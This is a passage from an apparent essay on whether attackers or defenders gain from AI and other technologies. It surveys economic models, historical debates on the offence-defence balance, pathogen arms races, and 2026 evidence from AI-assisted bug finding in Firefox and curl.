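The attacker's AI strengthens attacks, through h(a), and makes each unit of the defender's AI less effective, through δ(a). This loss of effectiveness is the "adversarial discount". The remaining term, s, measures how much information about attacks the defender can use.

Suppose the baseline chance of a breach is 20%, and the defender's investment divides the odds by four, which cuts the chance to about 6%. The attacker then invests enough to double the strength of attacks and halve the effectiveness of each unit of defence. The chance of a breach rises to about 17%. If the defence had kept its full effectiveness, the chance would have risen only to about 11%.

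The contest is in equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its own investment. Bono argues that at most one equilibrium has both sides investing, provided that attack investment has diminishing returns and the effectiveness of defence does not fall too quickly. It may fall as fast as 1/(1 + βa), where β sets the steepness of the fall, but an exponential fall can produce several equilibria. His proof has a gap because it lets the attacker anticipate the defender's response, whereas in the equilibrium he describes each side takes the other's investment as given. The result still holds for his main example, a fall of exactly 1/(1 + βa), when the calculation treats the other side's investment as fixed.

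If there is only one equilibrium and both sides adjust gradually, the contest reaches it from any starting point. A defender who invests late ends up in the same place as one who invests early, but suffers more breaches on the way. What the equilibrium looks like depends on the discount:

- With a shallow discount, a moderate level of defence makes AI-assisted attacks unprofitable, and the attacker stops investing in AI. Conventional attacks continue, so some chance of a breach remains.
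- With an intermediate discount, both sides invest. More defence at first encourages the attacker to invest, because there is more defence to undermine, and later discourages it.
- With a steep discount, both sides keep spending heavily and the contest settles there.

The steep case is stable but bad for the defender. When the defender chooses the best response, the breach probability is proportional to the square root of h(a)/δ(a). So if an attacker doubles the strength of attacks and halves the effectiveness of defence, the breach probability doubles, even after the defender adjusts its spending.

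Bono also considers a defender who must protect many systems with a fixed capacity to analyse warnings. Suppose that, with one system, an extra unit of the attacker's AI changes the breach probability half as much as an extra unit of the defender's. With ten systems that don't share warnings, it changes the probability five times as much. If every warning helps protect all ten systems equally, the ratio returns to one half. This restores the value of investing in defence, but the total chance of a breach still grows with the number of systems. Bono leaves out the cost of building a way to share warnings.

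### Removing openings for good

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares defences that need constant renewal with defences that remove a danger permanently, in a race against an attacker whose capability keeps growing. The paper is about AI agents that can take actions in financial systems. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System but are not writing on its behalf.

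A detection system must keep pace with the attacker. If the attacker's capability grows at rate g and the defender discounts future costs at rate ρ, the total discounted cost of detection is proportional to 1/(ρ − g). In an example with a discount rate of 10% per period, the total is 5 if capability stays constant, 8 if it grows by 3.75% per period and 50 if it grows by 9%. The total rises without limit as the growth rate approaches 10%. Deleting a dangerous function, such as an AI agent's access to a destructive tool, costs 2 in the example however fast the attacker improves, because nobody can exploit a function that no longer exists.

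The comparison shows which defences stay affordable, but not which are better value, because they protect against different harms. Nagaraj and Lee use detection to limit repairable damage and deletion to prevent irreversible damage. Deletion takes useful functions away from the owner as well as the attacker, a drawback Cohen also found with isolation. The one-off cost in the example does not include any lasting loss of usefulness.

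Where deletion is impossible, the defender can reduce the danger by hardening the system. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that the defender adds protection at a constant rate, while each unit of the attacker's capability opens new weaknesses at a second rate. Protection accumulates only while the attacker's capability is below the first rate divided by the second. In their example the rates are 0.3 and 0.5, so the limit is 0.6. In their model, hardening's long-run cost advantage over detection grows without limit as the attacker's growth rate approaches the discount rate, but only if new capability opens no new weaknesses.

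The race then has two possible outcomes. If it starts with enough protection and a weak enough attacker, protection builds up, the attacker's capability declines and the risk of irreversible harm falls toward zero. Otherwise, protection runs out and the risk grows without limit. All the forces balance at a point between these outcomes, but that point is unstable, because a small disturbance can send the race toward either one.

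The favourable outcome depends on the strong assumption that protection reduces the attacker's capability. There is some reason to expect this if harm is the attacker's only motive. In a separate calculation, protection that halves the harm from a given capability also halves the capability the attacker chooses to build, so the expected harm falls to a quarter. But an attacker may benefit from general progress in AI that continues whatever defenders do. If capability keeps growing exponentially, as it does in Nagaraj and Lee's comparison of detection and deletion, it eventually passes any fixed limit. The defender must then harden systems at an ever faster rate, or design them so that a more capable attacker finds fewer new weaknesses.

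Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and they say the main unknown is how fast offensive capability grows. Their analysis is therefore better evidence about what the outcome depends on than about which outcome to expect.

### Does the pattern apply to pathogens?

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to future work, but their four conditions can help analyse them. If each possible pathogen counts as a separate way of attacking, a pathogen attack clearly meets the gap exploitation condition, because the attacker needs only one pathogen against which the population has little protection.

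It also meets the condition of aggregative success, in a form worse for the defender than in the software model. In that model, each additional zero-day adds one to the attacker's total, but a single pathogen with a reproduction number above 1 can cause a nationwide epidemic even if every other pathogen is under control.

Local defence superiority holds for some pathogens and fails for others. When 95% of people are immune to measles, releasing the virus achieves little. But while the software model assumes that finding a flaw protects people from it, finding a new pathogen still leaves someone to develop a vaccine or treatment, produce it and get it to people. For some pathogens, no good vaccine may exist.

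Saturation is the hardest condition to meet. The number of possible pathogens is very large, and an attacker may be able to alter one so that it escapes existing vaccines. Suppose there are 10,000 possible pathogens and each side can cover 100 of them at random. The software formula then gives the attacker 99 pathogens that the defender has not covered. If both sides become ten times more capable, that number rises to 900. Equal growth would keep helping the attacker until each side covered 5,000.

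These figures leave out the response during an outbreak, when defenders can still isolate patients or develop a vaccine, so an uncovered pathogen does not guarantee a catastrophe. The four conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so failing one does not prove that growth will always favour the attacker. The result also depends on what the defender is trying to cover. Pathogen-agnostic defences, such as clean air and respirators, protect against routes of transmission instead of individual pathogens. There are few such routes, so defenders could conceivably cover them all, but the protection on each would have to be strong enough to stop an outbreak.

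## Have earlier arms races settled down?

Models of attack and defence can favour either side, depending on their assumptions, so this section looks at how earlier contests turned out. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that the balance between attack and defence has stayed much the same through all the major technological revolutions since 1400. He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects a new technology such as AI to change it.

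### The case for stability

Tabarrok's first evidence is a graph of the share of the world's people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The share varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. Technology improved fairly smoothly over those centuries while deaths rose and fell in cycles, so he doubts that technology explains much of the variation.

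His next example is computing, whose cost has fallen by a factor of ten million since the 1970s. Criminals gained access to enormous computing power, yet cyberattacks neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers in line with the growth of the economy and of the part that moved online. In biology, the cost of reading a human genome fell by a factor of a million, and he sees no resulting change in how often biological attacks happen or how much damage they do.

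His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and a hacker has to keep other people out of his own machines. If everyone needs both skills, a technology that makes one of them easier may not change who has power over whom.

### What the figures measure

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that war deaths are a poor measure of the offence-defence balance. The theory predicts more wars when attack is easy but longer wars when defence is easy, and long wars can kill more people. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a great advantage, yet the war is one of the peaks on the graph of deaths. Ben Stewart, in a reply to Tabarrok, gives older examples of the balance shifting, such as castles, which favoured defenders until cannon could break them. Deaths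 may depend mostly on how many people a nation will sacrifice before it gives up. If so, the graph could stay flat even when the balance shifts a lot.

O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and he is almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. That could mean attack has become stronger relative to defence over the long run, although better roads and administration also let states govern more land.

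The figures for computers have a different problem, because people decide what to put at risk after seeing how well they can protect it. One reply to *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of encryption. In the Second World War, elite teams competed to protect or break Germany's Enigma messages. Today anyone can download encryption software that probably no government can break, though spies can still get round it. The balance moved a long way toward the defender, and people responded by moving shops and banks online. Suppose they put things online only when they expect to lose no more than 1% a year. Losses will then be about 1% whether the internet holds $1 billion or $1 trillion of value, so the percentage is a poor measure of how good the defences are.

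### Swings and thresholds

The war graph's logarithmic scale also makes its swings look small, because a rise from 10 to 100 takes up only as much space as a rise from 1 to 10. The rate moves mostly between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which in a world of eight billion people means between 80,000 and 8 million deaths. Several replies to *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* accept that the rate tends to return to its usual range, but point out that a single swing could still be large enough to kill everyone.

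The peaks have also risen. O'Keefe reads the graph as showing no conflict above 100 deaths per 100,000 before 1600 and several per century afterwards. A commenter offered the less alarming explanation that the world wars involved much of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population, by the commenter's figure, but barely affected the world rate because it involved so few of the world's people. On this account, wars may not have become deadlier for the countries that fought them. But if losses that were once spread across places and decades now happen together, a global catastrophe is still easier to reach.

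The number of biological attacks may have stayed flat simply because an attack still costs more than would-be attackers can raise. Suppose an attack costs $1 billion and no would-be attacker can raise more than $1 million. The price can fall by 99% without causing a single attack, and the danger appears only when it has fallen by 99.9%. A reply to *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* applies this reasoning to genome sequencing, which the commenter estimated had been cheap enough to matter for only about eight years. The price of sequencing is also a rough guide to the cost of an attack, because sequencing only reads a genome, and making and spreading a pathogen takes other skills and materials.

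Some weapons are absent from the historical record because the few people able to build them had no use for them. In another reply to Tabarrok, the writer gwern gives the example of "salted" nuclear bombs, which would spread long-lasting radioactive contamination. Gwern considers them clearly feasible, but a government has no reason to want them if it intends to keep living on the same planet. Fewer than ten states ever had the choice, so their restraint is weak evidence about what a larger and more varied group would do.

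### Attackers with nothing to defend

The reason Tabarrok gives for a stable balance does not apply to everyone. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, pointed out in the replies that a person who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen is not also a defender. David Manheim concluded that if the need to defend oneself explains past stability, biological weapons deserve more worry, because some of the people who might use them have no such need. This is the most damaging reply because it holds even if Tabarrok is right about both the history and the reason for it.

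A state usually does have something to defend, but its restraint can disappear too, if a defence against one kind of attack removes the deterrent against another. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on security policy, gives an invented example. A country called Stateground has stockpiled a highly transmissible pathogen but never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Its neighbour then builds impenetrable walls to keep out invading armies. The walls would also keep the disease inside the neighbour's territory, so Stateground can now attack without infecting its own people.

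An attacker that does need to defend itself may still do permanent harm first. O'Keefe notes that stronger neighbours have conquered or wiped out many societies throughout history. The conquerors may later have lost their advantage, but that did not restore the societies they had destroyed.

### Do defenders adapt in time?

Tabarrok's *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024) gives a second reason to expect stability, which does not require attackers to be defenders. He compares fears of a new weapon to the "peak oil" forecasts of the early 2000s, which predicted that dwindling oil supplies would bring down modern economies. The forecasters projected rising prices but ignored how people would respond to them. If oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker will pay at most $200 for each barrel it needs, and only $150 if it can use $150 of vegetable oil instead.

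Similarly, accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, and the Secret Service responded with an armoured car and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any defence that costs less than losing the carrier. Owners can spend more to protect more valuable targets, and this spending partly offsets a shift toward attack.

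This argument limits the loss, but the limit can be very high. If the cheapest adequate defence costs $9 billion per carrier, the navy keeps its ships but is almost as badly off as if it had lost them. One of the first replies to *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* was that it assumes what it needs to prove, that defence stays cheap relative to the new weapon. The defence also has to exist before the attack. A navy that loses one carrier can still buy protection for the rest, but nobody can do that after an attack that leaves no survivors.

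Another reply gives an example from ecology. When rabbits are plentiful, foxes multiply and eat more of them. Rabbits then become scarce, foxes starve and the rabbits recover. This cycle continues as long as neither population falls to zero. The commenter expects such a balance to last when conditions change slowly compared with how fast each side adapts, and to break when a large change comes quickly. Another commenter objected that complete extinction is hard to produce in these systems. The first replied that large habitats give prey places to hide, but extinctions are common in sealed jars of plants and insects.

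Defenders find it harder to keep up when the cost of attack falls quickly. Suppose they always need a year to respond to a cheaper attack. If the cost halves every ten years, it falls by about 7% while they prepare. If it halves every three months, it falls by 94%, and a defence designed for the old cost may be useless by the time it is ready. The comparison with foxes also understates the defender's problem. Foxes decline when rabbits do because they eat rabbits, and a thief similarly depends on other people's wealth, but a group bent on destruction does not need its victims to survive.

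### The Red Queen

In evolution, two sides can keep improving without either gaining a lasting lead. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen named this the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. A species has to keep evolving to hold its position because its predators, parasites and competitors are evolving too.

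Van Valen proposed the hypothesis to explain a pattern of extinction. He found that, within a given group of organisms, a lineage's chance of dying out stayed roughly constant however long it had already survived, so millions of years of successful adaptation did not make it safer. If that chance were 2% per million years, about 36% of lineages would be left after 50 million years. A contest can therefore stay balanced throughout and still eliminate most of its participants.

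### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The arms race between myxoma virus and rabbits has an unusually complete record because researchers kept the original virus and could compare later strains with it. Australian scientists released the virus in 1950 to control European rabbits. The original strain killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*. After a private release in France in 1952, the virus also spread through Europe, and Britain lost an estimated 99% of its wild rabbits, as Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) report in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*.

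The virus then became less deadly. Mosquitoes carry it from one rabbit's skin to another's, so a strain that killed within two weeks had little time to spread. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system soon controlled them. Strains between these extremes took over. Kerr and colleagues report that the strains that predominated in Australia for the next 30 years still killed 70–95% of laboratory rabbits, whose ancestors had never faced the virus.

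Wild rabbits survived more often because they had evolved resistance. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers took rabbits without acquired immunity from each new generation and infected them with the same strain of myxoma virus. The share that died fell from 90% to 26% over seven yearly outbreaks. Resistance spread because rabbits without the right genes died. Seven human generations would take most of two centuries, so people facing a new pathogen need faster defences such as vaccines.

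The contest between rabbits and the myxoma virus also seemed to slow, but an outside change restarted it. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) combined 37 Australian trials from 1950 to 1995 in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Rabbits' resistance rose quickly for about ten years, then levelled off for at least another ten. It rose sharply again after the authorities introduced European rabbit fleas, which spread the virus among young rabbits in winter. Cooke and his co-authors argue that these steps do not fit the Red Queen hypothesis, under which they would expect a steady rise on both sides. By the 1990s, some strains of the virus caused the immune system to collapse and killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had.

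A pathogen also need not become mild over time. Myxoma virus causes only a skin tumour in its natural host, a South American rabbit, and biologists once thought that such contests naturally ended this way. Kerr and colleagues cite work by Robert May and Roy Anderson showing that this happens only if a pathogen's spread does not depend on how much harm it does. Natural selection can moderate a pathogen only after its release, which is too late for the first victims of an attack.

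### Smallpox

The contest between smallpox and its human hosts ended in eradication rather than a balance. The disease killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. A worldwide campaign of vaccination and case tracing eliminated it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign had advantages that few others would have: the virus had no animal host in which to survive, its symptoms were easy to recognise, one vaccine gave lasting protection, and no one was redesigning the virus to escape that vaccine.

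Some risk from smallpox remained. In 1978, it killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, that studied the virus. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold official stocks. Smallpox now causes no harm from year to year, but a release today could do more harm than one in 1970 because countries have stopped vaccinating the general public, leaving far more people without immunity.

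### What a stable past is evidence for

The history gives fair grounds for optimism about ordinary losses such as theft and fraud. These happen often, victims usually survive and learn from them, and most attackers want to keep what they gain. A forecast that assumes defenders will not respond to a new method of attack will usually be too gloomy. That optimism should weaken if attacks begin to improve much faster than defenders can respond.

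The record is much less informative about a catastrophe that would end the contest, because nobody would be left to record it. The record also does not show that the risk is high. O'Keefe observes that the worst wars killed barely more than 1% of humanity, and he does not think a war that kills nearly everyone is likely. But even at a yearly risk of 1%, fifty years without a catastrophe would be more likely than not.

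## Are exploitable software flaws running out?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that more searching eventually helps defenders rests on the assumption that searching substantially reduces the number of flaws left. Security researchers were arguing about whether it does long before AI tools could search code, and the evidence from 2026 has not settled the question.

### The dispute before AI tools

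In 2005, Rescorla searched a public database of vulnerabilities for signs that people find fewer flaws in a program as it ages. He saw no convincing decline. If a program has so many flaws that removing one makes little difference, announcing a flaw may do more harm than good by alerting attackers before every user has installed the patch.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested the idea on better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority and record every change to the code, which let them work out when each flaw had entered. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years and separated the flaws present in the first version from later ones. Reports of the original flaws did become rarer, but slowly, and the median one survived for at least 2.6 years. It helped that 61% of the code in the last version had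 not changed since the first, because searchers can use up the flaws in unchanged code, whereas new code adds more.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are working methods of attacking through flaws that are not yet public. They estimated that an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection.

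That low rate supports Rescorla's view that attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws. However, the RAND figure counts only rediscoveries that became public, so it excludes cases where a second attacker found the same flaw and kept quiet. The people who built the collection may also have chosen flaws they expected others to miss.

### How overlap reveals what is left

Researchers can estimate how many flaws a program contains by searching it twice and comparing the results. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

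Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, a second finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10% of the first team's flaws. If its 50 flaws are also 10% of all the flaws, the total is 500. Together the teams have found 140, so about 360 remain.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But some flaws are much easier to find than others, and two teams will tend to find the same easy ones. In a program with 100 easy flaws and 2,000 hard ones, the first team might find 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and the second 40 easy and 10 hard. They will have about 32 in common, almost all of them easy, so the formula gives a total of about 156 when the true number is 2,100. A large overlap can therefore mean that both teams have found nearly everything their methods can find, while many flaws remain for someone with a better method.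 The estimate will be too high if the teams search different parts of the program, because they will then have few finds in common even when few flaws are left.

### Firefox and the claim that defects are finite

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, for flaws. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks, and 22 of the resulting fixes were for security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more security flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

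Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month. According to monthly figures reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, it fixed an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and never more than 31. The number rose from 25 in January 2026 to 61 in February and 76 in March.

The surge came from several sources. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, people outside the organisation reported 41 of April's bugs. Mozilla's own searches found another 111, in addition to the 271. These 111 were divided about equally among bugs found by Mythos but fixed in other releases, bugs found by other AI models, and bugs found by methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to make it fail.

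Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Not every one is a practical attack, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer, and an attacker usually needs a second flaw to escape it. Mozilla generally does not build exploits to check which flaws an attacker could use, because it prefers to spend the time finding and fixing more of them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and the newest Firefox entry shown in *Mozilla Firefox*, a page on the vulnerability-tracking site stack.watch, dates from October 2024. Few of the new finds seem to have been used in attacks, although CISA can list only the attacks that somebody noticed.

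Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that software defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. It argues that attackers had an advantage because machines missed some flaws that skilled people could find. An attacker could spend months of an expert's time on one such flaw, while a defender had to find every one and could not afford enough experts. If a model can do the experts' work cheaply, the attacker loses this advantage. Mozilla had found no category of flaw that people could discover and Mythos could not.

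Mozilla also reports that Mythos found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. If each new model uncovered kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, defenders would never know how many flaws remained. Mozilla does not expect that, because programmers divided Firefox into parts that people can understand.

Any program that stops changing has a finite number of flaws, so the fact that flaws are finite does not show that they are close to running out. Two weeks after making the claim, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Mozilla also warned that its reasoning could fail if AI writes more of the code. Programs might then become too complex for people to understand, and their flaws could become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

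In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier shared Mozilla's optimism, writing that the technology favours defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox normally updates itself, and over 100 people contributed code to the repair effort. Many other programs have neither advantage, and heise online doubts in *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two* whether all software will receive the same treatment.

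### Have the Firefox fixes slowed down?

Mozilla publishes a list of security fixes with each release, but the number of entries is a misleading measure of how many bugs were fixed. Each entry has a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and for years Mozilla grouped many of the bugs its own staff found under one number. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042145* (2026) counts 41 entries for Firefox 150, three of which covered 316 bugs. An earlier bulletin, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025111145* (2025), counts 16 entries for the November 2025 release, so by entries alone the April surge looks like a rise to about two and a half times the November figure.

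Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate entry for each memory-safety bug its staff find, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). It also moved to a new release every two weeks. The 167 entries for Firefox 159 therefore do not show that the browser suddenly became worse.

Flaws reported by independent researchers are easier to compare because they had their own entries both before and after the change. The table counts them by the reporters' names in Mozilla's advisories for Firefox 153 (2026), Firefox 154 and Firefox 155, excluding reports from Mozilla's staff and the AI company OpenAI. The figures for Firefox 159 come from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*.

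| Release | Date in 2026 | Weeks since the last main release | All entries | From independent researchers | Independent finds per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 153 | 21 July | 5 | 63 | about 57 | about 11 |
| Firefox 154 | 18 August | 4 | 58 | about 44 | about 11 |
| Firefox 155 | 1 September | 2 | 29 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 2 | 167 | 24 | 12 |

There were 41 outside reports in April, or about 10 a week, so this rate had not fallen in six months. The rate could have stayed steady even as flaws became somewhat scarcer, if more people were searching for them with better tools.

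The total has probably fallen from its peak. Firefox 160, released on 10 November, had more than 100 security fixes, according to Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026). Together with the 167 in Firefox 159, that makes at least 267 in about four weeks. As far as the two ways of counting can be compared, this is well below April's 423 but still about twelve times the 2025 monthly average. Some decline was to be expected, since April's figure included a new model's first sweep through decades of old code.

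OpenAI's contribution to Firefox 159 is a reason to think that many flaws remain. Mozilla credited the company with reporting 41 of the 167 flaws, including 34 from Codex Security, an AI tool that searches for vulnerabilities. All 41 were high severity. Mozilla had been scanning its own code with strong models for months, yet OpenAI still reported dozens of serious flaws that Mozilla had not fixed. Some may have been introduced recently, but if many were old, the two searches overlapped less than they would if few flaws remained.

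### Curl: one flaw in May, eighteen in June

Curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. It has 176,000 lines of code, far fewer than a browser has, and its developers have tested it heavily for years. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually full records.

In April 2026, Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* proposed a way to tell whether a project is running out of flaws. If tools can find almost every flaw, they should soon be finding only recent mistakes, so the age of newly reported flaws should fall toward zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall too. In his graphs for curl, neither the age of vulnerabilities nor the rate of fixes had started to drop. He concluded that zero bugs was not close, but acknowledged that one project is weak evidence.

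Evidence from the next month seemed to point the other way. Someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl and sent Stenberg a report claiming five confirmed vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, the curl security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg thought Mythos found so little partly because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find.

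Curl's June release then fixed eighteen vulnerabilities, which Stenberg called a record for a single release. One had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. January's release had fixed six, by Stenberg's count, and March's had fixed four, according to his *Release presentation* (2026). A strong tool had reported almost nothing in May, yet within weeks other searchers had found enough flaws to set the record, so a short list from one tool is poor evidence that few flaws remain.

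The following release fixed only nine, but curl's maintainers had refused to accept vulnerability reports for all of July because they were exhausted, so the low count was no sign of depletion either. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced twenty-two for the release planned for 14 October, including one of high severity. Curl had published only two others at that level since 2021. The October batch would bring the year's total to 67. In April, Stenberg had forecast about 50 for the whole year and called that an explosion.

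### What a surge of findings shows

More fixes could mean that the search for flaws has improved, that programmers are adding flaws faster, or that defenders are working through a limited number of flaws and will soon have fixed them all. All three can happen at once, and a monthly total of fixes is not enough to tell them apart.

The 2026 surge in discovered flaws came mostly from better search, backed by many more hours of work, rather than from a rush of new flaws. The strongest evidence is the flaws' age. Besides curl's flaw from 2001, Mythos helped Mozilla find a 15-year-old bug in Firefox's handling of one web page element and a 20-year-old bug in a component that transforms documents. Firefox's monthly fixes also rose seventeenfold between January and April, far faster than programmers are likely to have added flaws.

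Developers may still be introducing new flaws faster than before. Stenberg notes that any bug fix can create a new flaw, and that the fixes AI tools suggest are sometimes incomplete or wrong. But curl's developers now use AI reviewers to catch mistakes before new code goes in, and Mozilla plans to scan each change as it arrives.

Each correct fix removes one old flaw, so Mozilla has certainly removed hundreds, but we don't know what share of the total that is. Ozment and Schechter's method could give a much better answer if the effort spent looking for flaws were also recorded. For example, a project could keep a copy of its code from January and run the same tool, with the same budget, on the current version every six months. It would record whether each flaw found was already in the January copy, and fix them all.

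- If the old flaws number 100 in the first run, 40 in the second and 15 in the third, the tool is using up the old flaws that it can find.
- If they stay near 100, the stock is so large that the fixes barely affect it.
- If the new flaws rise from 10 to 30 to 90, programmers are adding them faster, or adding ones that are easier to find.

A better tool would need to be compared with the first one on the same code on the same day. If the first tool finds 15 old flaws and the better one finds 60, the extra 45 come from better search. The project could then check how many flaws appear on both lists. The evidence for depletion becomes convincing when several different tools, including new ones, keep finding few old flaws and mostly the same ones.

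The curl project already tracks the age of its vulnerabilities, but it graphs the average over its whole history, which changes slowly. The ages of the flaws in each new release would show a shift much sooner. Mozilla's advisories give neither the age of a flaw nor the effort it took to find, so the Firefox counts cannot show whether exploitable flaws are running out, however many years they cover.

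### Closing a whole class of flaws

Defenders can prevent some kinds of flaw instead of finding each one. Of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, 97 were "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. An attacker who controls what the program puts there next may be able to take over the program. The programming language Rust prevents these errors in ordinary code. Mozilla has written parts of Firefox in Rust, but says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code.

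A change of design can have a similar effect. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, which are templates that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla made those prototypes unchangeable by default instead of repairing each case. Mozilla later saw in its logs that AI models had tried this route many times and failed. This is a real example of the family repairs in Majumdar and Chavan's model.

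### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the main proof in 2009.

They first wrote a specification, a precise description of what the kernel may do in response to every possible request. They then translated the meaning of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code into mathematics and proved that the code can do only what the specification allows. A proof-checking program verified each step. If the specification lets a program write to memory only with permission, for example, the proof shows that this holds for every combination of programs, permissions and requests, not only those someone tests.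 The proof also rules out use-after-free errors and several other common flaws in the C code it covers.

Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from changing or reading another's data without permission. Researchers also proved, for some processors, that seL4's machine code matches its C code, so users of those processors no longer had to trust the compiler to translate it correctly.

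The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new methods and tools. Curl has about twenty times as many lines as seL4, and a browser is far larger. Developers must also update a verified program's proof whenever they change the code. Verification is therefore best suited to small, stable components that isolate larger, less trustworthy programs from each other. A flaw may still compromise one of those programs, but a verified kernel can stop the damage from spreading.

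All of these proofs start from assumptions. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and a few hundred lines written in the processor's own instructions were correct, and that the hardware behaved as the mathematical model described. It also assumed that the specification was correct.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way modern processors save time. A processor often predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can leave data in the cache, a small memory that is faster to read than main memory. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor run instructions using a secret, then time a series of memory reads to find out which data is in the cache and work out the secret from that.

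The seL4 proofs remained valid, but their model of the hardware included neither such guesses nor timing. A program could therefore obey the specification and still learn a secret by timing its own reads. The kernel's logic had no error to correct, so seL4's developers had to add defences against a route the model left out.

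## Why do attackers get in even when flaws are found and fixed?

A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. They can also get in with a stolen password, which requires no software flaw. Many break-ins seem to result from poor organisation, which better management could correct. Attackers have a structural advantage only if some of these openings would remain even when defenders had as much skill and money as they do.

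### One Windows flaw, from discovery to the last old machine

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw, writes and tests a patch, and publishes it with a short description. Each customer then has to check whether it uses the affected version, test that the patch will not break anything, and install it.

Attackers can get in when those who know about a flaw delay reporting it, or when users delay installing the patch. Both happened with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about it for years and had a method of exploiting it, called EternalBlue, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. The NSA told Microsoft only after hackers had obtained the method. Microsoft then released a patch, and about a month later a working exploit became public. A month after that, in May 2017, a program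 called WannaCry used the flaw to lock the files on hundreds of thousands of computers that didn't have the patch, causing more than $4 billion in losses.

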